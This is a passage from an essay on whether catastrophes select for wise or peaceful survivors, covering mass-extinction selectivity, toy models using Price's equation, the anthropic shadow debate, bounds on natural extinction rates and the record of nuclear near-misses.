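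Real extinctions rarely fit the "field of bullets" model, in which species die at random. According to *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events*, extinctions are often strongly selective, and survival depends on where and how a species lived. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* confirms that in ordinary times, a genus (a group of closely related species) does best if it has many species and lives over a wide area.

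Mass extinctions seem to favour different traits from those that help in ordinary times. In 1986 David Jablonski compared how well marine molluscs survived the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs with how well they survived the ordinary times before it. Before the extinction, a genus was more likely to survive if it had many species, if its species were widespread, or if its larvae drifted and fed in the open sea. None of these made a difference in the mass extinction, but a genus was more likely to survive it if the genus as a whole lived in many regions, even if each of its species kept to a small one.

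Later studies mostly agree. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* reports that a wide geographic range also helped in at least some other mass extinctions, but much less than in ordinary times. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* suggests that mass extinctions are less selective overall, and that the traits they select for vary more from one group of animals to another. Death tolls show no clear break between ordinary and mass extinctions, but according to *Forty years later*, most palaeontologists still treat them as two kinds of event because what helps survival differs between them.

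Fossil species lasted about four million years on average, and Raup infers that whatever finally killed them was too rare for natural selection to have prepared them for it. A civilisation that has governed itself well for thousands of years may be just as unprepared for its first engineered pandemic. But unlike a mollusc, a civilisation can think about a danger it has never met, which is some reason for comfort. If the danger is of its own making, as nuclear war is, the civilisation's character surely matters more than it would for an asteroid.

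Within a civilisation, though, character may have little to do with who survives. Australians who survived a nuclear winter, for instance, would do so because of their farms and fisheries, whether or not they had opposed the war. Bunkers might also save some of the people who started it.

Selection and luck can also combine to cause an extinction. Raup describes the heath hen, a bird once common from Maine to Virginia. It was good to eat and easy to kill, and by 1870 hunters had wiped it out everywhere except the island of Martha's Vineyard. A refuge founded there in 1908 with fifty birds had brought the population to about two thousand by 1915. The next year there was a fire, a hard winter, an influx of hawks and a disease from domestic turkeys, and the species never recovered. It had lost almost all its range because it was tame, but the rest was bad luck that it could easily have survived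 when it lived in half a dozen states.

It's hard to tell from a single outcome whether something survived by luck or merit. Biologists can sometimes run the process again, though nobody can do this with the history of a civilisation. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* describes two types of bacteria that had lived together in a laboratory population for thousands of generations when one died out. When the researchers thawed samples frozen before the extinction and let them evolve again, the lost type survived every time. They concluded that it had probably died because of a rare accident, perhaps soap left in a flask, and not, as one might expect, because the other type had become the better competitor.

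A disaster that kills regardless of merit can still determine who comes next. Mass extinctions account for only a small share of all extinctions, but *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review by Jablonski, notes that some of their effects are permanent. The civilisations that survive could likewise owe their survival to accidents.

### Selection without offspring

Natural selection usually works through offspring. If a drug kills 99 of 100 bacteria and the survivor is resistant, the survivor multiplies, and soon there are more resistant bacteria than before. Its descendants vary slightly in resistance, and the drug spares the most resistant. Over many rounds, the bacteria can become far more resistant than any in the original population.

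Civilisations that die out leave empty places, which the survivors' descendants may not fill. In 2014 the biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued that selection can work without reproduction. He was defending the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth habitable. Critics had objected that natural selection can't have shaped the biosphere, because there is only one and it doesn't reproduce. Doolittle replied that if things differ in traits that help them last, the more durable ones will make up a growing share of what remains.

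An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how little this kind of selection does for any one civilisation. Let *z* be some trait, such as caution, and *s* a civilisation's chance of surviving. A bar marks an average over the whole group, and E is also an average. The change in the group's average caution is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,z)}{\bar s} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(s\,\Delta z)}{\bar s}$$

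The first term represents sorting, and its covariance, Cov, measures how far survival and the trait go together. The second term represents the change, Δ*z*, within the survivors. Survival alone contributes only the first term, so the average can rise without any civilisation changing. The covariance also doesn't show why the trait and survival go together. In Sober's toy, being green would covary with survival as much as being small does.

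Suppose that half of 1,000 civilisations are safe, with a 1% risk of destroying themselves each century, and the other half are reckless, with a 20% risk. After five centuries about 476 safe ones and 164 reckless ones remain, and about 361 are gone. The safe share has risen from 50% to 74%, and the average risk has fallen from 10.5% to 5.9%. In Price's equation, the rise of 24 percentage points is the covariance between being safe and surviving (0.156) divided by average survival (0.639). The second term is zero because no civilisation has changed.

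If both types had faced equal risks, the safe share would have stayed at 50%. A danger that kills both types at the same rate doesn't change an existing imbalance either. If supernovae and asteroids killed an extra 10% of both types every century, only about 378 civilisations would remain, but 74% of them would still be safe.

Civilisations might not differ much. NASA's *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self-Destruct?* (2017) describes the idea that intelligence itself drives civilisations towards unsustainable growth and accidental self-destruction. If every civilisation has this flaw to the same degree, catastrophes cannot select against it. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, whose book prompted the article, disagrees and expects humans will probably find ways to cooperate against the largest threats.

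Survival probably depends on both character and luck. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* models this for fossils. Each genus has a fixed toughness, and each extinction removes the weakest, so the genera that have lasted longest are tough even though none of them has changed. The model then multiplies each genus's toughness by a new random number, its luck, at every extinction. With no luck, toughness alone determines which genera survive, but with a great deal of luck, every genus runs the same risk and a long history of survival is no sign of toughness. Adjusting the amount of luck lets the model predict survival in the fossil record very accurately, but nobody knows how much of a civilisation's survival is luck.

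Survivors may also improve. Doolittle's argument allows for this, since whatever lasts longer has more time to acquire further traits that help it last. Civilisations can also learn. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line to each other. But learning belongs to the second term of Price's equation, and it comes from near misses and hard thought, not from the destruction of civilisations too far away for us to see.

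Selection with offspring would begin if civilisations founded colonies that inherited their character. It would favour those that spread, which need not be the safe ones. Suppose the 500 safe civilisations stay at home while the reckless ones start with 500 worlds. Each reckless world has a 20% risk per century, and those that survive found a colony every two centuries on average. After five centuries there would be 476 safe worlds and about 1,240 reckless ones. We see no sign of other civilisations, which suggests that this hasn't happened anywhere near us, but it is a possible future for the civilisations that the first comfort relies on.

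### Do aggressive civilisations destroy themselves?

Sagan's version of the first comfort is probably the best known. In *Cosmos*, Sagan (1980) supposes that 1% of civilisations survive their "technological adolescence", which would put about ten million civilisations in our galaxy. Most would be far older than ours, and we could do nothing if one of them came here. He thinks worrying is pointless, because civilisations that have lasted so long have probably "learned to live with themselves and others". Quotewise, a collection of quotations, credits him with the blunter line that "the aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, almost always".

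*Speculations on the First Contact* goes further and argues that every civilisation past this stage must have developed ethical rules and learned to respect the pace at which other beings evolve.

A species that settled every quarrel with its most powerful weapon wouldn't last long after inventing nuclear weapons, so a very old civilisation probably has some way of avoiding all-out war at home. But to avoid destroying itself, a civilisation only needs to live peacefully with its own members, not with others. It may also have survived by luck. Sagan allowed for that in *Pale Blue Dot*, in a passage that Stafforini quotes in *self-destruction*, where the civilisations that perish are those "not so lucky or so prudent".

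*Cosmos* also contains invented entries from a galactic encyclopaedia. They give humanity a 40% chance of surviving the next century, and a much older civilisation called "We Who Became One" a 99% chance of surviving the next million years. Sorting alone could produce this contrast, because the most fragile civilisations would die first even if none learned anything.

The science fiction writer David Brin, in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, thinks that Sagan had plain moral and political motives for claiming that civilisations destroy themselves. Sagan also believed that life and intelligence are common, so he needed some later obstacle to explain the silence, and self-destruction could be that obstacle. The claim may still be true, but the silence is weak evidence for it because people adopted the claim to explain the silence.

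Brin worries that a species might settle into feudalism for good. Almost every human society that acquired farming and metals came to be ruled by a small class that cared most about staying in power. Such a class would fear anything that might upset the order and might never allow spaceflight. Brin counts this stagnation among the ten best explanations of the silence. It would also be one way for a civilisation to avoid destroying itself, because it would never develop the most dangerous technologies.

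In a reply to Brin, Hanson objects to treating aggression as a single quantity that falls as a society advances. Violence has declined, but Hanson thinks part of the change is that people have become better at choosing their targets. They start fewer pointless fights and are quicker to exploit those who can't fight back. Hanson's example is academics who are polite to their equals but unfair when reviewing the work of rivals who can't retaliate. Aliens could also be considerate among themselves and still treat us badly.

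Peter Turchin, who studies how societies evolve, reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Aliens*. He accepts that a person's risk of dying at the hands of other people has fallen at least tenfold over the past few thousand years, and he attributes this to people cooperating in larger and larger groups, which suppressed violence inside them. Wars between societies grew bigger, though they killed a smaller share of the population. Wars between culturally different peoples have also been much more likely to end in atrocity and genocide, because each side finds it easier to see the other as less than human. Humans and extraterrestrials would already be different species, so neither would need to dehumanise the other. Even a morally advanced visitor might be dangerous, and Turchin imagines one so appalled by how we treat the planet that it cuts the human population to 500 million.

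Hanson's and Turchin's objections show that a civilisation can keep the peace it needs at home while being cruel abroad, and human history has many examples. They don't show that old civilisations would be hostile. But the possibility of cruelty abroad is a serious problem for anyone who takes comfort in catastrophes selecting survivors, because the civilisations that go on to shape the universe will deal with whoever else is there.

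Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, give a different explanation for peace between the stars, based mostly on distance. In their model, empires grow so slowly that neighbours would typically meet only after about ten million years. If a million civilisations each lasted a million years, about a hundred would be in contact with another at any time. If they each lasted 100,000 years, practically none would. So if civilisations outgrow war within about their first 100,000 years, there would be no interstellar wars. Distance keeps young, warlike civilisations apart, but Newman and Sagan simply assume that old ones have become peaceful.

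Newman and Sagan also argue that a civilisation must limit its population to avoid severe overcrowding. At 2% growth a year, even an empire that expanded at the speed of light would fill every habitable planet within its reach to Earth's present density after about 500 years. In *Xenology*, Brin accuses them of trying to "make excuses for extraterrestrials". Even if Newman and Sagan are right about the limit, people might have small families by choice or because a government forces them to, and either would be enough for survival.

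### What each danger would favour

Which civilisations survive depends on what threatens them. Oesterheld works through several cases in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*. Early filters, such as a rare origin of life, mainly make civilisations scarce, while late filters also change which values are common among the survivors.

| Danger or obstacle | What it would favour, according to Oesterheld |
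|---|---|
| War with weapons of mass destruction | Peaceful civilisations |
| Dangers that need large-scale cooperation, such as climate change or risky experiments | Civilisations that coordinate well and restrain their curiosity and growth |
| Lack of interest in settling space | Adventurous civilisations |
| Asteroids and supernovae | No particular values |
| Disasters that change a civilisation's values without destroying it | Civilisations that avoid them, and whatever values the disasters produce |
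| Loss of control over AI | Careful, peaceful and well-coordinated civilisations |

Oesterheld calls all of this speculative. A civilisation that quickly founds a colony on another planet is less exposed to asteroids, but Oesterheld thinks this effect is negligible, because complex life would probably not have evolved in a region where impacts were frequent enough to matter.

War gives us the least reason to take comfort in the way catastrophes select survivors. Oesterheld lists traits that may go with peacefulness, including democracy, capitalism, a world government and global authoritarianism, and some of these are opposites. A civilisation may be at peace because its members tolerate their differences or because they have few. It may rely on weapons of mass destruction to deter attack or do without them. So if we learned that the survivors of a nuclear age were peaceful, we would still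 know little else about them.

The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, who also replied to Brin, imagines an ancient species that allowed only conformists to breed and neutered or killed the rest. After enough generations its members would behave as their society expected almost by instinct, and they would hardly need a government or police. Such a species might be very unlikely to destroy itself in a war. Barkow adds that the same conformity would make it slow to change and could leave it vulnerable to a sudden change in its environment.

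Different obstacles can also favour opposite traits. Oesterheld's dangerous experiments favour caution, while settling space favours boldness. Suppose there are 500 careful civilisations and 500 bold ones, and a technological disaster spares 90% of the careful and 50% of the bold, leaving 450 careful and 250 bold. If half of the remaining bold civilisations settle space but only a tenth of the careful ones do, there will be 125 bold settlers and 45 careful ones. Most of the civilisations that settle space would then be of the type that the disaster was more likely to destroy.

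We can apply Oesterheld's point about authoritarianism to the example of 1,000 civilisations by adding a third type. Suppose half of the 500 safe civilisations are peaceful and free, and the other half are oppressive, with governments that prevent catastrophe by watching and controlling everybody.

| Type | Risk per century | At the start | After five centuries | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
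| Peaceful and free | 1% | 250 | 238 | 25% to 37% |
| Safe but oppressive | 1% | 250 | 238 | 25% to 37% |
| Reckless | 20% | 500 | 164 | 50% to 26% |

The oppressive civilisations gain exactly as much as the free ones, so there is one oppressive civilisation for every free one, as there was at the start.

Over longer periods, even a small difference in risk would decide which type prevails. If the oppressive civilisations had a risk of 0.5% per century instead of 1%, then after 50,000 years about twenty of them would remain, along with one or two free ones and no reckless ones. If the free civilisations had the lower risk, the numbers would be reversed and the outcome would be much more comforting. Nobody knows which type has the lower risk. A world tyranny could ban dangerous research everywhere, but its subjects would be afraid to point out its mistakes, and rivals for power might fight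 over it with the weapons it had kept from everyone else.

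## What our own survival so far tells us

The second comfort is that humanity has survived so far. Unlike the fate of distant civilisations, our history is some evidence about our character, because a reckless civilisation is less likely than a cautious one to last long.

Trammell gives a simple case in the discussion under Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about a philosophy paper of the same name. Suppose two theories about a danger seem equally likely. Under the first, the danger has a 1/2 chance of killing everybody each year, and under the second, a 1/10 chance. Our chance of surviving a year is then 50% under the first theory and 90% under the second. If we survive one, the probability of the second theory rises from 50% to 0.9/1.4, or about 64%, and our estimate of next year's risk falls from 30% to about 24%. After ten safe years we could be more than 99%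 sure of the second theory, but we would still expect a risk of about 10% each year, because the risk is at least 10% under both theories.

### The anthropic shadow

Some writers deny that survival teaches us even this much, because of an observation selection effect. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-killing events are rare. Observers can exist only where no such event has happened, so all of them will look back on a past without one, however dangerous the universe is. On this view, Earth's record would look the same if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years and we had been extraordinarily lucky. We would then have no reason to expect our luck to last.

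*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extends the worry to disasters that only sometimes kill everybody. In one example, a disaster has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 200 such planets, about 100 would have no disaster in the first period and 10 would survive one. Only 10 of the 110 planets that still had observers would then have a disaster in their past. Survivors who took that share as the risk would estimate 9% when the true figure is 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the disaster, the larger the error. For events that would certainly kill us, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

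The anthropic shadow could be alarming if the idea were right. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Alexey Turchin (2022) accepts it and infers that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action could set it off. He has runaway global warming in mind.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that our own survival could not distort. Life on Earth could have continued if Mars had collapsed into a black hole, yet no planet from Mercury to Neptune has done so in 4.6 billion years. This evidence can't rule out frequent vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space itself, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it reached them. For vacuum decay, they used the date of Earth's formation. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe arrived. Earth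 formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this calculation contains a basic error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to last its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate. The calculation works only for disasters that would have stopped the planet from forming if they had come earlier. An asteroid can't destroy a planet before it forms, and a stray black hole would probably have moved on by then. Vacuum decay would prevent planets from forming, so the bound may still hold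 for it.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

The more radical reply is that there was never any bias to correct. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that we should base our beliefs on the evidence we have, and that this evidence is no weaker just because we couldn't easily have had any other.

Thomas imagines an Earth with one inhabitant per generation, of whom Jack is the latest. Jack knows how deadly supervolcanic eruptions are and wants to know how often they happen. He checks the geological record and finds some eruptions, none of them fatal. Jill studies Earth's geology from Mars, where nobody is at risk, so unlike Jack, she could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings. She should expect the true frequency of eruptions to be close to the recorded frequency, like somebody who tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. But Jack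 knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely on one eruption rate than on another. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

The factor of 5.5 is arithmetically correct but leaves out part of the evidence. Suppose Jack's record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and that 90% of eruptions are fatal. Jack is comparing two theories, one that puts the chance of an eruption per period at 1/2 and one that puts it at 1/11.

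- Given that the Earthlings survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely on the 1/2 theory, because the survivors on a violent planet are the ones who happened to have few eruptions. This is the anthropic shadow.
- Surviving eleven periods in the first place is about 280 times as likely on the 1/11 theory.

Together these favour the 1/11 theory by about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same odds. In general, if each eruption leaves a chance *q* of survival, the chance of surviving *k* eruptions is *q*^k, whatever made the eruptions frequent or rare. So once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal.

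The shadow seems plausible partly because it resembles cases in which selection does hide the evidence. If you fish with a net that has six-inch holes, catching only big fish doesn't show that the pond has no small ones. Thomas replies that the answer depends on why the net has big holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that all the fish are big. Our existence after a long history is similarly evidence against a dangerous planet, because such a planet would have made our existence unlikely.

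Crisford had reached much the same conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a disaster that kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People under a blue sky would tend to have had fewer disasters than average, but they could still estimate the rate correctly by counting past disasters. Crisford also imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival taught you nothing, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for players who switch.

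In the discussion under Rose's post, Will Howard objected to Thomas with another game. A player keeps drawing balls from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. At some point the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk. Any Jack who reaches this choice has never seen a red ball, so he will draw again even if a fifth of the balls are red. Jill's earlier draws were only practice, so she would have seen the red balls and taken the 10% risk. Howard concluded that Jack should distrust his record, but withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Players who survive many rounds mostly have jars with few red balls, and for them another draw is the better choice.

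### Reasoning about who one might have been

Thomas's argument does not depend on choosing between two principles that philosophers use to draw conclusions from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, meaning everyone who exists and whom you might have been. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also think it more likely that you live in a world with many people in your position.

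Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, explains SIA with an example from John Leslie and Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On SSA, you were certain to be in one of them after heads and had a 1% chance after tails, so you should favour heads by 100 to 1. On SIA, you should have favoured tails by 100 to 1 before you saw your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

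If birth order replaces room numbers, SSA leads to the doomsday argument. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, supposes that humanity will number either a billion or a trillion people in total, with equal probability. If you are among the first billion, SSA favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which implies that humanity will probably end soon. SIA cancels this update too.

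But SIA also has a strange consequence. Bostrom imagines two theories of physics that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA could tell physicists that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true, and that they need not run the experiment that would decide between the two. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues, however, that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions.

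The anthropic shadow argument fails under both SSA and SIA. Taylor supposes that the Cold War was equally likely to have carried a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and that half of all humans would be born after it if humanity survived. Under either principle, somebody born after the Cold War should then favour the lower risk by 90 to 1.

They don't always agree so exactly. In Trammell's example, both give the milder theory a 64% probability if the world can last no more than two years. If a third year is possible, SSA gives about 60%. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that a second inhabited planet has a similar effect, lowering the SSA figure to about 61%. Trammell replied that this difference comes from the doomsday argument, which makes SSA favour worlds with fewer people, and not from missing records. In any case, the difference is small compared with the effect of a real shadow, which would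 have kept the probability at 50%.

Crisford found one way to get the full shadow. It requires many inhabited planets and a reference class containing only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as you do in yours. "The same point" is hard to define for aliens, and Trammell knows of nobody who has argued for such a class. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a framework in which the choice of reference class makes no difference to the substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough. A class this narrow is unlikely to qualify.

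Our survival, then, is ordinary evidence about our own planet, but not about planets in general. Scott Alexander asked in the same discussion how Thomas's view fits with the fact that we live on a habitable planet when most planets can't support life. Trammell answered that our long history is a reason to think Earth is hospitable, but that it would be confused to conclude the same about other planets. The second comfort depends only on the point about Earth.

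### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

The evidence about natural dangers is strong because the record is so long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate how high the risk from all natural causes together could be, including causes that nobody has thought of. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is

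$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

where *T* is the lifespan of the species. They then ask how large μ can be before our survival becomes very hard to explain. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, a species would last that long only about once in a million times.

The bound tightens if the record starts earlier. The table compares each yearly risk with a negligible one of 1 in 100 million.

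| Start of the record | Years survived | Risk that makes our survival 10 times less likely | Risk that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

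The figures in the third column are only moderately secure, since outcomes ten times less likely than the alternative sometimes happen. But even the weakest of them, 1 in 87,000 a year, is just over 0.1% per century.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether a selection effect could have distorted these bounds. Suppose that a species must pass some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. Observers would then exist on a dangerous world only if a species passed the step before something killed it. If the step takes a million years on average but extinction typically comes after 1,000, the rare species that succeed will do so quickly and look back on a history of only about 1,000 years. Our long record is therefore still evidence against high extinction rates. In their model, the selection effect always raises the bounds by less than a factor of two.

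Our survival record would be useless as evidence only if humans needed a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to become observers, with no chance of getting there earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the correction for observer selection is unnecessary even in the fixed-time case, because it takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, and their surviving that long is evidence that the extinction rate is low.

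Other evidence is consistent with the bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Only 18 mass extinctions, including the smaller ones, have occurred in the past 541 million years.

The calculation assumes that the danger has stayed the same or fallen since the record began, so it doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or powerful AI, which our ancestors never faced. Some natural risks have also changed, since a disease that would once have killed one isolated group can now spread by plane. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they say that this conclusion relies far more on speculation.

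### Eight decades of nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If we apply the same formula to those 81 years, the tenfold standard rules out only yearly risks of nuclear war above about 2.8%. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within the next century would be 94%. At a yearly risk of 1%, 81 years without nuclear war would have about a 44% chance, so it would not be surprising.

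Our record of avoiding nuclear war is weak evidence because it is short, and selection has little to do with it. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who knew about the war. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that, if such wars were common, most people might expect to live after one. Our 81 years without one therefore count for as much as any other 81-year record would. Such a record is about four times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.2% as with one of 2%. That is some evidence that governments have managed their weapons well, but it is far from conclusive.

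John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, even if the odds were one in three and only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious bound on the risk from natural causes.

By some accounts, an officer named Vasily Arkhipov dissuaded the captain of a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the same crisis. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

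The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that luck was essential to some of these escapes, and that people who ignore its role become overconfident about how well anyone can control nuclear weapons. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the missile crisis, put its outcome down to "plain dumb luck". Others credit deterrence, since leaders on both sides knew how badly a war would damage their own countries. Skill and luck can also both contribute to the same escape. Petrov showed good judgement, but it was partly luck that somebody with his judgement was on duty that night.

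The number of crises we have survived is evidence about how dangerous they were. Suppose there have been ten as serious as these. If each had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be under 2%. So either we have been very lucky, or the typical crisis was less dangerous than Kennedy thought his was. The second explanation is more likely unless we have strong independent reasons to believe the high odds. If each crisis had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 60%. That is more reassuring, but if crises kept coming at the same rate, the chance of a nuclear war over the next hundred years would still be about 46%.

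Whatever kept the peace may also not last. Deterrence between two superpowers is weak evidence about a world with more nuclear states, and no evidence about the danger that worries Sotos, that thousands of people could make a deadly pathogen. We have hardly any track record with the newest technologies.

### Why an easy past may mean a hard future

The lack of any sign of other civilisations makes our safe past less comforting, because an easy past would mean that more of the filter lies ahead of us. Katja Grace's undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), shows that the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes this worry much stronger.

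In the two earlier cases, either one suitable planet in 10^21 gets as far as we have, or one in a million does. With 10^22 such planets, the first case has ten civilisations at our stage and the second has 10^16, each with a far smaller chance of becoming visible. We would expect about one visible civilisation in both cases, so the empty sky is not evidence for one over the other. But SIA favours the second by a factor of 10^15, because it has that many times more civilisations in our position. Under SIA, even someone who had thought the second case a billion times less likely than the first should now favour it by a million to one.

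In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace asks why SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument but not this one. The ordinary argument compares worlds with the same number of people in our position but different numbers after us. Here, the worlds differ in how many civilisations are in our position, so nothing offsets the extra weight SIA gives to worlds with more of them.

In a summary of the thesis, *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace argues that we needn't settle which principle is correct before we start to worry. A third approach, full non-indexical conditioning, favours worlds in which somebody is more likely to have exactly your experiences. Its results are generally close to SIA's, because a larger population makes such a person more likely. SSA's results depend on the reference class. If the class includes later people who have escaped the dangers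 ahead, SSA favours worlds in which few such people ever live, and so a larger future filter. If the class includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA favours smaller filters between them and us. With other reference classes it may do neither, so its support for Grace's conclusion is less reliable.

Hanson was persuaded, and wrote in *Very Bad News* that self-indication "implies doom" if there is a Great Filter. The argument also casts doubt on Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's reassuring conclusion that the filter is probably behind us. Finnveden thinks that their paper relies on a strong assumption about this kind of reasoning, which readers can easily miss. The self-indication assumption would give much less weight to worlds where life hardly ever begins, and their conclusion depends mostly on those worlds.

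Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, replies that SIA doesn't lead to doom. A civilisation that spread across space could run computer simulations of earlier periods, with vastly more people who seem to be in our position than all natural civilisations contain. SIA would therefore favour a universe in which some civilisations do expand and we are in one of their simulations. If the simulations contained a trillion times as many such people as the doomed civilisations do, SIA would favour that universe by a trillion to one. We could then infer little from SIA about whether unsimulated civilisations face a filter ahead.

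Simulated people may be impossible, or may not be conscious. But SIA multiplies even a small chance of conscious simulated people by an enormous number of observers, just as it multiplied the small chance of a large future filter, so it is difficult to accept the method for the filter and reject it for the simulations. Xu doesn't endorse SIA and prefers Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which is about how to act rather than which observer one probably is. Without SIA, the argument for a large future filter is much weaker, though we still have only 81 years of evidence about nuclear weapons and far less about anything newer.

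## Survival of the species and welfare of its members

The third comfort is the thought that the species will survive even if a disaster kills most people. This is probably true of nuclear war, since most analysts expect some people to live through even a severe nuclear winter. It is less clear how much comfort anyone should take from it.

A species survives if a breeding population remains, whatever its size or condition. Welfare is how well a member's life goes for that member. Because survival is a property of the group and welfare is a property of individuals, a species' chance of survival can rise while its members' welfare falls, or the reverse.

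Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, but we can't infer from their numbers how well they live. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broilers, or chickens raised for meat, in 2007. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a disagreement about how these birds fare. Herzog calls their conditions "Dante-esque", because the birds are so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying in dirty litter, and many develop blisters and sores. Norwood and Lusk reply that the birds have plenty of food and water, and that only about 5% die before slaughter. They think broilers lead "short, unexciting lives" without suffering on a large scale.

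The welfare of a species' members can improve while its survival becomes less likely. If birth rates fall as Dougan forecasts, each generation could be more contented than the last while the population shrinks to a few thousand. A population that small might die out after a few bad years, as the heath hens on Martha's Vineyard did.

A war that killed 99% of people would leave about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. That is far more than a species needs to continue. But if the deaths were random, a survivor who had known 100 people would on average have one of them left.

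It can also be hard to say what has to survive. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and still much like ours in character. Humanity would be biologically extinct, but many people would not think of this as extinction. In the opposite case, our lineage survives but loses most of what we value in it. The Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, for example, are descendants of ours who live in comfort in the year 802,701 but have lost most of their strength and intelligence.

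### Evolution without the things that make life good

Nobody in Wells's story planned the Eloi. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) examines how competition could produce something worse, and challenges the belief that evolution tends to lead to ever more valuable forms of life.

Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants. In our past this happened to include love, music, play and curiosity. Bostrom suggests that some of these spread because they were hard-to-fake signals. A good dancer or a witty talker showed possible mates and allies that they were healthy and clever. If future people could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting others inspect their minds, dancing would take time and energy without bringing any evolutionary advantage.

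Bostrom describes two ways this could go. In one, minds run on computers and can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better. Those that hand over the most do best, until perhaps nobody is conscious, although the economy is still growing and its machines are extremely intelligent. In the other, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because those that make time for friendship, art or sport lose out to those that don't.

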